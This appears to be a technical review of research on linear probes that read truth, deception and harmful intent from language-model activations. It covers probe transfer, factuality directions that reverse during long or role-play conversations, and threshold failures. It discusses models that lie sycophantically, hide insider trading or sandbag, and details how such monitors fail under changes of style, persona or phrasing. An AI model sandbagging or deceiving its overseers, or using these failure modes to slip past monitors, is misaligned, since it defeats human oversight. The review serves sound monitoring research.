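Another problem is that some of the sycophantic lies may not be lies. A model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have been persuaded. Its new answer would then be an honest mistake, which a good truth probe shouldn't flag. Ying and colleagues filtered the data, but a change of answer alone doesn't show whether the model was persuaded or was flattering the user.

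Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both a 70B and an 8B Llama model, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B one. The probes' directions also became less similar, and Qwen models followed the same pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their experiments don't test this, because post-training could change the geometry and the behaviour separately.

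### A better measure of similarity

Ying and colleagues think that low cosines have misled earlier work, because most of the variation in their activations lies in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without this affecting their scores. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

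For example, the probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the activations vary only along the first coordinate, the two probes rank every input identically, and the weighted cosine is 1.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This improvement is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was fitted on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well.

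The measure still helps explain why an ordinary cosine can be low when transfer is good. But an operator can't use it as a warning about a new kind of lie, because computing it requires activations from the new domain and a probe already fitted there.

### General and specific directions coexist

To find the most general directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The next few directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones, also did well across the domains, so a direction that works across all of them isn't necessarily the only one that does.

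After the directions that several domains shared were removed, probes fitted on individual domains were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. This is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist alongside the general ones. It also explains how a probe fitted on one domain can fail elsewhere, since the probe may use both kinds of direction and nothing in its training data separates them.

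Steering gave the opposite ranking. On factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring but not for control. Both effects are small, though, changing the odds by only about 5 to 7 percent.

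How a direction is fitted may matter more than how general it is. In Marks and Tegmark's 13B model, a direction fitted by logistic regression to statements about cities achieved only 13 to 19 percent of the full effect on the model's verdicts, while the difference in means from the same statements achieved 77 to 90 percent. A fairer test would compare general and specific directions that are both differences in means.

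All of these scores also depend on how much the wording of the statements reveals about whether they are true. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements about the five kinds of truth, and false statements written by the same model may share phrasing across topics. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve. A re-examination of four well-known sets of probing results, including results on truth, found that some claims held up against a floor computed from the text, while the text largely explained others.

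### Why a joint probe does not settle the question

With their joint probe, Ying and colleagues found a single direction that separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every domain they tried. They take this as confirmation that a general truth direction exists, and in one sense it is. But such a direction can exist even if the domains have nothing in common.

Suppose seven tasks each have their own truth direction, at right angles to the others. Within each task, true and false answers lie 6 standard deviations apart along that task's direction and don't differ along the other six. Adding the seven unit vectors gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on every task, because one vector in the sum separates that task's true and false answers. On an eighth task, with a direction at right angles to all seven, the same probe would do no better than chance. Ying and colleagues suggest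 that general directions may be combinations of specific ones, which would explain why the general directions steer poorly.

The more informative test leaves out a whole kind of data during training, and its results are mixed. Liu and colleagues' probes reached about 70 percent accuracy on new types of task, well above chance but below the 79 percent they reached when the training data included those tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on the task they left out. Bürger's general truth direction transferred well from simple statements to lies told by the model, but probes trained on several kinds of truth did poorly on sycophantic lies.

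Failure in this test wouldn't prove that no shared direction exists either, because the remaining data may not be varied enough to identify it. But an operator monitoring a new kind of input can't use a direction if finding it requires examples of that input. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, and warn that new types of deception may still escape detection.

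## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

A truth probe that transfers well between datasets can still fail later in a single conversation, because everything said so far becomes part of the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with a factuality direction in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. A few turns of conversation could reverse the direction for questions on the topic under discussion, while the positions of general facts along it changed little. The reversal is clear, but its meaning is disputed. The model may have stopped representing the facts, it may be playing a character, or the direction may never have tracked facts.

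### How the margin score works

The study uses yes/no questions, and "yes" is the factual answer to about half of them. Some are general, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concern the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences). The main model is Gemma 3 27B, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Append a question to a conversation, or to an empty context, and fill in "Yes" as the model's answer. Do the same with "No".
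2. Record the activation at the answer token in both cases.
3. Fit a logistic regression that separates factual from non-factual answers, using 90 percent of the general questions.
4. Apply the same regression to other questions at later points in a conversation.

Filling in both answers lets the researchers see how the model represents an answer that it would not have given.

For each question, they subtract the score of the non-factual answer from the score of the factual one. The sum of these differences is the margin. Here is an invented example with two questions:

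| Question | Scores at the start (factual, non-factual) | Difference | Scores at the end (factual, non-factual) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (factual answer "no") | 2, −2 | 4 | −3, 1 | −4 |
| 2 (factual answer "yes") | 3, −1 | 4 | −1, −2 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −3 |

If a conversation lowered every score by 2, a fixed alarm threshold might fail, but the margin would stay the same. A general bias towards "yes" would also leave it unchanged, because the bias helps on one question as much as it hurts on the other. A negative margin therefore indicates a real reversal, though not necessarily on every question. In the example, the scores for question 2 are still in the right order at the end.

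### Opposite day

The simplest test is a short, hand-written exchange. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then answers two questions wrongly, for example by saying the Earth is larger than the Sun.

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the direction on questions with no earlier conversation. It separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly on those questions, but much less well after the opposite-day announcement. After the examples, the separation reversed, with non-factual answers scoring as more factual than factual ones. A direction for ethics also reversed.

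They suspected that this direction tracked whichever answer the model treats as the correct one to give. Chat models normally learn to answer truthfully, so for ordinary questions the expected answer is also the factual one, and the regression can't separate the two. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, labelled them by fact, and refitted the direction. The later factuality experiments mainly use this refitted direction.

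### Two conversations that reverse their own topic

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, which had been published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed positive.

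The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions that it answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
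| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result because questions about chakras have less ambiguous answers. Philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, so the "factual" answer to a question about qualia is partly the answer developers trained the model to give.

The stability of general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well it separated general questions after these same conversations. But the ordering of the conditions was the same at every layer where they could read factuality reliably, from about layer 24 onwards. Moving the probe to a later layer would therefore not help here, unlike with the reversal on negated statements, which Poulis and colleagues found only in early layers.

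The reversal also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and when they used the original direction, fitted without opposite day. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, did worse. After a long conversation, it often ranked false answers above true ones, even for general facts.

### An argument, a correction and two stories

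In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth with each message, depending on which side the model was playing.

A single turn could also partly undo a reversal. The researchers added a message to the chakras conversation telling the model that it was under evaluation and asking it to review its responses, followed by a scripted reply that criticised the earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. The margin for general questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly, so the margin can change without a matching change in the answers.

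Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less than the conversation about consciousness did. The user asked for a story, the model wrote one, and the questions followed. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed them somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that taking part in a role matters more than reading unusual content. The comparison is suggestive, but the stories and conversations also differ in their number of turns and in the claims they contain. A closer comparison would put the chakras conversation word for word inside a story.

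### Other models

The same pattern was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Larger models may adapt their representations more to context, or the 4B model may follow long conversations less well.

Qwen3 14B also showed the reversals under the opposite-day prompt, for both factuality and ethics. It was unsuitable for testing the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, and a direction can't meaningfully reverse on questions where it had no reliable order. The evidence from a second model family therefore covers only this simplest prompt.

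### Steering backwards after the chakras conversation

For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, which predicts at the token just before the answer whether the answer will be "yes" or "no". Pushing along this direction in an empty context made the model more likely to say "yes" to all questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

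The chakras conversation made the whole set of questions anti-steerable on average, but an operator who had tested the vector only on the consciousness conversation would have had good reason to trust it in long contexts.

The researchers don't treat this as proof that the factuality direction causes the model's answers. The steering direction comes from a different token position, where activations serve a different function. The factuality scores are measured when the answer is already in the text, so the activations at that point can't influence it.

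### Has the model lost the fact?

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't permanently erase information stored in them. But the activation at the answer token might no longer contain the factual answer, or might contain it along another direction. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell which of these happened, because they never fitted a probe on questions about the topic within the conversations. If such a probe separated factual from non-factual answers to new questions on the topic, the activation would still contain the information.

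Two later studies ran comparable tests in simpler settings. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it reports a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either, and more of the same data cannot distinguish them. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − a.

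The probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, which looks as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe fitted on both ally and rival conversations had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. However, the combined probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu also tested a version in which models had to work out the bit from a comparison. The combined probe still reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and the models in that version didn't deceive reliably.

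von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to the chakras conversation. They gave models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they placed both the true answer and the persona's answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. A new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and never fell below 0.900 on any of three models, one of which was Gemma 3 27B. At least for personas set up by a single prompt, then, the ordinary facts remain easy to read.

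### Did the direction track the expected answer?

The same study gives good evidence that many truth probes track the expected answer. In one test, the user asks for a sum in square brackets, and the model gives either the right number in the wrong brackets or the wrong number in the right brackets. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes it compared ranked the wrong number above the right one in most pairs. The ninth did well on this test but scored below chance on two of the study's four other tests.

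Lampinen and colleagues built their refit to exclude this explanation. A direction that followed only the expected answer would be wrong on most of the opposite-day training examples. But the refit can reduce the influence of the expected answer without removing it. Suppose a direction adds 2 points for the factual answer and 1 point for the expected answer, and subtracts the same amounts for their opposites:

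- On ordinary questions, the factual answer scores 2 + 1 = 3.
- On opposite day, it scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is still positive.
- If the activations in the chakras conversation no longer carry the factual signal, it scores 0 − 1 = −1.

The direction passes both tests in its training data but still reverses in the chakras conversation. Opposite day may be especially easy because a model has to work out the real answer before it can give the opposite, a step the chakras conversation doesn't require. In this example, the reversal comes from both a leftover sensitivity to the expected answer and a faded factual signal, so both explanations can be true.

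Yet von Klinski and colleagues succeeded with nearly the same remedy. They trained a new probe on plain and negated statements, along with questions where the prompt demands the false answer. It scored 0.976 on the persona test and 1.000 on the brackets test, while a similar probe trained without the forced false answers scored 0.885 and 0.105. Their personas came from one prompt instead of a long exchange. They also read the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, after a whole sentence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read it at the word "Yes" or "No". Either difference could explain why the new probe's direction held while Lampinen and colleagues' reversed.

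### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model represents as factual whatever would be factual for the character it is playing. This explains the swings during the argument, the weak effect of stories, and the finding that a replayed script works about as well as a conversation the model wrote itself.

The refitting result is also consistent with this view. On opposite day, the speaker knows the real answer but says something else, so the refitted direction could track what the speaker believes. The character in the chakras conversation appears to mean what it says, so a direction that tracks the speaker's beliefs would reverse there.

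But the argument between two copies can't separate the effect of role-play from that of the expected answer, because the expected answer also changes with the side being argued. Role-play also doesn't usually reverse a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. A prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time, but claims the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether exists, still scored about as low as other false claims.

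Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers also raised the scores of these claims only slightly, by 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's answers much more than its representation of what is true.

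The two studies may have reached different results because the prompts about Darwin described a person and an era, while the chakras conversation contained many claims about chakras in the model's own voice. The factuality direction may move only after a character has argued for a claim in the conversation. That would also explain why general facts did not shift, since nobody in the conversation disputed them.

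### Drift along the assistant axis

If role-play causes the reversal, a measure of the model's current role should change when the factuality direction reverses. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *The Assistant Axis* for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged its activations over its responses in each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it responds as its normal assistant self, minus the average over the roles it fully adopted.

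They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing tasks, the model stayed near the assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, it drifted far from that end. The consciousness conversation that reversed the factuality direction is of this kind.

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which would fit the rapid swings in the argument between two copies. However, messages within a conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones.

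In the factuality experiments, the test question is the latest message, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking it could change the model's role. A question about sound in a vacuum may return the model to its assistant role, while a question about qualia may not. The earlier turns must still matter, though, because the same question about qualia gave the usual result in an empty context.

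Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed to prevent drift, could test the role-play explanation directly. It sets a minimum for an activation's position along the axis. If the minimum is 5, capping moves an activation at 2 by 3 units in the assistant direction and leaves one at 6 unchanged. If the role causes the reversal, capping during the chakras conversation should restore the factuality margin. If the margin stayed negative while the model went back to behaving like the assistant, role-play would be a poor explanation.

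### Gradual evidence and sudden switches

A reversal after only a few turns doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a conversation as evidence about which persona is speaking:

log-odds of the persona = starting log-odds + evidence from the context

Suppose the log-odds of the persona start at −4 and each turn adds 2. The persona's probability then goes from 2 percent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent, so most of the change in behaviour happens over two turns even though the evidence grows steadily. In the fitted model, though, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual answers on held-out steering strengths, across five personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism.

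In this account, a steering vector adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context. The vector that had the opposite effect after the chakras conversation doesn't fit this, unless it had come to represent something else. The account also predicts only the model's answers, so accurate predictions can't show whether the model's representation of fact has changed.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured change in the activations themselves. In *Priors in Time*, they found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation, and that the correlations changed with position in the text. They argue that sparse autoencoders wrongly treat each token's activation as independent of the ones before it. Strong dependence on context makes drift plausible, but it doesn't imply that any particular concept's direction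 will reverse.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) measures this more directly by fitting a new direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighbouring turns are the most similar. The minimum for fitting a direction was only five examples of each class, so individual directions are probably noisy, but noise alone would not make neighbouring turns more alike than distant ones. Because the directions differ between turns, the study also fits one direction on all turns together. The equivalent for factuality would be to include topic questions from many points in many conversations when fitting the direction.

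### Mechanism and missing tests

No one knows how a conversation changes the factuality scores. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests one reason they might depend on context. If false statements cluster in the same documents, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the current document is reliable. In a set of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. Those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are only a rough measure of whether its statements are false. If the model tracked reliability for the conversation as a whole, the scores for general facts would also have shifted, so this explanation requires the model to track reliability separately for each topic.

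There are also few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues chose dramatic examples, and their results don't show how often ordinary conversations reverse a factuality direction.

The most useful next experiment may be to run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation, which would take little work. They tested the probe on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which that conversation reversed the factuality direction, but only on single-turn conversations. The experiment would show whether better training data is enough. If the probe still ranked the factual answers higher, the facts would have been readable from the model's activations throughout. If it reversed too, a long conversation would be changing the activations in a way that a one-line persona does not.

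## Probes for deception and harmful requests outside their training data

No training set can include every kind of harmful request or lie, so a safety monitor has to recognise kinds that are missing from its probe's training data. Research probes for deception and harmful requests score almost perfectly on held-out examples from their own datasets, but often much worse on other datasets. The causes vary, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

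### Probes that learned the form of a request

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of dangerous questions.

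| Test data | Correct label | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (other ordinary instructions) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43% |

The last two datasets contain only harmful requests, so their accuracy is the share of requests that the probe caught. One probe on Gemma 27B caught none of HarmBench while flagging 10 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts. Its AUROC could still be as high as 0.90, because the harmful prompts could all score just below the threshold but above the other 90 percent of Dolly prompts. The drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the threshold shifted or the probe learned the concept incorrectly.

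In follow-up experiments, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the false alarm rate fell from between 64 and 79 percent to between 0 and 17 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which use dangerous-sounding words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

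So the probes had learned the wrong concept. In their training data, only harmful prompts had this form and vocabulary, so both predicted the label as well as harm did. The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than the result from the cleaned prompts, because these probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless anyway. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would show whether the probes detect any harm without the familiar form.

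Two further results show that simple cues are enough to score well on the standard test with held-out prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84 and 100 percent. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94 to 98 percent. Neither result proves that a probe on the last layer uses the same cues.

A natural fix is to add the cleaned prompts to the training set as harmless examples, so that the form of a request would no longer predict its label.

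### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

The models themselves can recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly, they classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts in four datasets correctly. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, put the question to the model before reading the probe, an idea that Tillman and Mossing had tried on GPT-4o in 2025:

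1. After the user's message, append a 29-token instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign.
2. Read the activation at the last token of the instruction, before the model writes anything.
3. Remove the instruction from the model's stored state, so that the user's answer does not change.

Each probe was trained on all but one of 13 datasets and tested on the one left out. The experiment also included an off-topic fact about the ocean, a request to read the message carefully, and a request to classify the input as "A" or "B" with neither letter defined, to test which part of the instruction matters. The table averages the results over the nine of the 13 datasets that contain malicious prompts.

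| Model | AUROC: no instruction | AUROC: "A" or "B" | AUROC: malicious or benign | Caught at 1% false alarms: no instruction | Caught: "A" or "B" | Caught: malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The meaningless labels raised AUROC about as much as the real ones, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the classes are. Naming the real classes helped at a strict threshold, though mostly on Llama and Gemma. Even then, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts.

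Without an instruction, David and Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench, neither of which it had seen in training. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught only 15 to 42 percent of AdvBench. David and Fomin trained on a dozen datasets instead of two, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold fixed in advance. Much of the poor detection that Wang and colleagues found may therefore have come from narrow training data and a badly placed threshold.

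The concern raised by the cleaned-prompt experiment remains, however. Many of David and Fomin's harmless examples are ordinary chat and instructions, which a probe can distinguish from attacks by their form. The "A" or "B" result rules out attack vocabulary in the instruction as the source of the gain, but the probe could still be reacting to trigger words in the user's message. David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself. Running the probe on the cleaned prompts and XSTest would test this directly.

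On Gemma, they also found what looks like a rotated direction. They computed the difference in means between malicious and harmless prompts separately for each source of attacks. Without the classification instruction, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, and a direction built from all sources but one separated the remaining source's malicious prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.74. With the instruction, the cosine similarity rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93. Reading the model at a point where the directions agree fixes the problem without needing a separate probe for each source.

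These directions come from whole datasets rather than matched pairs, so they include each dataset's style. The off-topic instruction also raised the transfer AUROC to about 0.93, so reading activations at a later position may explain much of the improvement. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without any instruction (0.93 and 0.96).

### A threshold set on the wrong harmless prompts

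An operator usually chooses a probe's threshold by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen this way keeps false alarms at the intended rate on real users' prompts. They trained a linear probe for each of four chat models on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, then set each probe's threshold so that 5 percent of 200 Dolly prompts would trigger an alarm.

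The same threshold flagged 12 to 20 percent of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 15 to 26 percent of those in WildChat, two collections of messages from real users. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false alarms there back to about 3 to 5 percent, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 77–95 percent to 40–71 percent.

The probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly scored unusually low, and real users' messages scored closer to the attacks. Recalibrating the threshold gives the operator the intended false-alarm rate, but the probe still separates attacks from real users' messages less well than it separated them from Dolly. If every score had shifted by the same amount, recalibration would have fixed the false-alarm rate without reducing detection.

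A high AUROC can hide this problem. Another detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.92 for one family of attacks on Llama 3, but caught only 0.2 percent of them at the recalibrated threshold. That can happen if nearly all the attacks score above 92 percent of harmless messages but below the top 5 percent. The researchers call this an operating-point failure. The linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the same family, which is a ranking failure that no threshold can fix.

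### Seven kinds of harm in Olmo

Harmful requests range from threats of violence to searches for someone's home address, and a single direction may not represent them all. Olmo 3 7B is an open model with published checkpoints from its whole training run, so researchers can compare the directions for different kinds of harm and track them through training. For each of seven kinds, the direction is the difference in mean layer 15 activations between up to 1,000 harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions.

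The seven directions remain distinct throughout training. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stay close together, the one for privacy violations is the clearest outlier, and those for hate speech and discrimination fall in between. Some of the similarity arises because all seven are computed by subtracting the average of the same ordinary instructions, so they share whatever distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful dataset.

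The grouping is also partly visible before training, when the network's weights are random. A random network hasn't learned that fraud resembles theft, but it still passes on information about which words a prompt contains. For the same reason, the directions already separate held-out harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with a very high AUROC. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowers this early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stays close to 1 for violence and privacy.

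Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts are a harder test because they keep the form of the harmful ones. On them, the untrained network scores near chance, and AUROC broadly rises during training. Directions from later in training therefore seem to carry some information about harm, although a high score on the original test is not evidence that they do.

The directions also rotate during training, gradually within each phase and more sharply between phases. The largest single shift comes when the base model becomes a chat assistant. All seven directions follow nearly the same pattern, which suggests that training reorganises the whole activation space rather than each kind of harm separately. Directions from the first 10,000 steps work throughout pretraining but get worse after the model becomes an assistant. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards work in both stages.

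An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore refit or at least retest its probes. The differences between kinds of harm are a reason to report results for each kind separately, but they don't prove that each needs its own probe. As with truth, a single direction can still work well across several kinds even when their individual directions differ.

### From role-play to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information and a model deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

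Probes transferred much worse on smaller models. On five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagging responses as less deceptive than non-sandbagging ones, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27. However, the responses came from the 70B model, and the difference in format may partly explain the result, since the role-plays are free text and the sandbagging set uses multiple-choice answers.

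Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find the part of a role-play probe that generalises. Their method uses the principal components of the activations:

1. Average the layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each role-play response, and find the first 100 principal components.
2. For each component, show a language model the eight examples that score highest and the eight that score lowest.
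3. Ask it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere.
4. Run the rating twice and keep the components that get the highest rating given, a 6, both times. This leaves 19.
5. Train a probe on the role-play data using only those components.

For comparison, they also searched for the best components using labelled examples from the test setting, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. The table gives AUROCs.

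| Test | Ordinary role-play probe | 19 components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

In a third test, where the model has to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

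The comparison with test labels suggests that the ordinary probe had learned the wrong concept. The role-play data contained enough information to fit a good probe, but it also contained many cues specific to role-play, and nothing in the training distinguished those cues from the useful information. Restricting the probe to a subspace removes some of them. The retained components include one that contrasts denial or deflection with giving details, and another for hedging in the style of a press release.

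The search chose mostly different components for each test, although Yoo and Skapars describe the result as a small transferable subspace. Only five components appeared in more than one selection, and none appeared in all three. There is also a hint of reversal, because the AUROC fell below 0.5 when Yoo and Skapars chose the components that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging but weighted them using role-play. At least some components must therefore point towards deception in one setting and honesty in the other. Either a rotated direction or a correlated feature whose relation to deception changes would produce this effect.

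### Coordinates built from characters

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also restrict the probe to a few directions, but they get them from characters that the model plays instead of from the training examples. For deception, the procedure is as follows:

1. Have Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The questions concern what to disclose, for example when handing over a troubled project.
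2. Average the layer-14 activations over each character's responses, which gives one vector per character.
3. Subtract the average of all these vectors, and find the principal components of what remains.
4. Replace each activation in a training dataset by its positions along the first three components, and train a probe on those three numbers.

The first component cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters, and the model's default assistant persona fell near the honest ones. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the procedure for sycophancy, using characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. They tested probes on five datasets for each behaviour.

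A probe with three weights is much less able to fit patterns specific to one dataset than a probe on the original activations, which has about 3,000 weights and, here, between 84 and 599 training examples. With three weights, AUROC on other datasets rose for most pairs of training and test data, and rose most where the ordinary probe had transferred badly. AUROC fell for some pairs that already worked well and in some tests on the training dataset itself.

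That pattern is limited evidence because almost any different method of similar quality would produce it. Weak pairs have the most room to improve, and strong pairs have the most room to fall. The sycophancy test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each. At 40 examples, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. The controls were a random single direction and principal components of the dataset. Components built from unrelated characters, such as pirates and chefs, would be a better test of whether the honest and deceptive characters matter.

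The ordinary probes for sycophancy transferred well within each of two clusters of datasets but poorly between them. The model may represent sycophancy along different directions in the two clusters, or the label may cover two behaviours. Three of the five datasets concern validating people, being indirect with them or accepting how they frame a problem, which may differ from endorsing a false claim. Persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters, so the two have something in common. A combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

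### Training on more than one style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports the clearest success for better-contrasted training data. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, deception probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, their average AUROCs were 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. The original probes evidently relied on features of one style to classify text as deceptive, and training on varied styles was enough to correct this.

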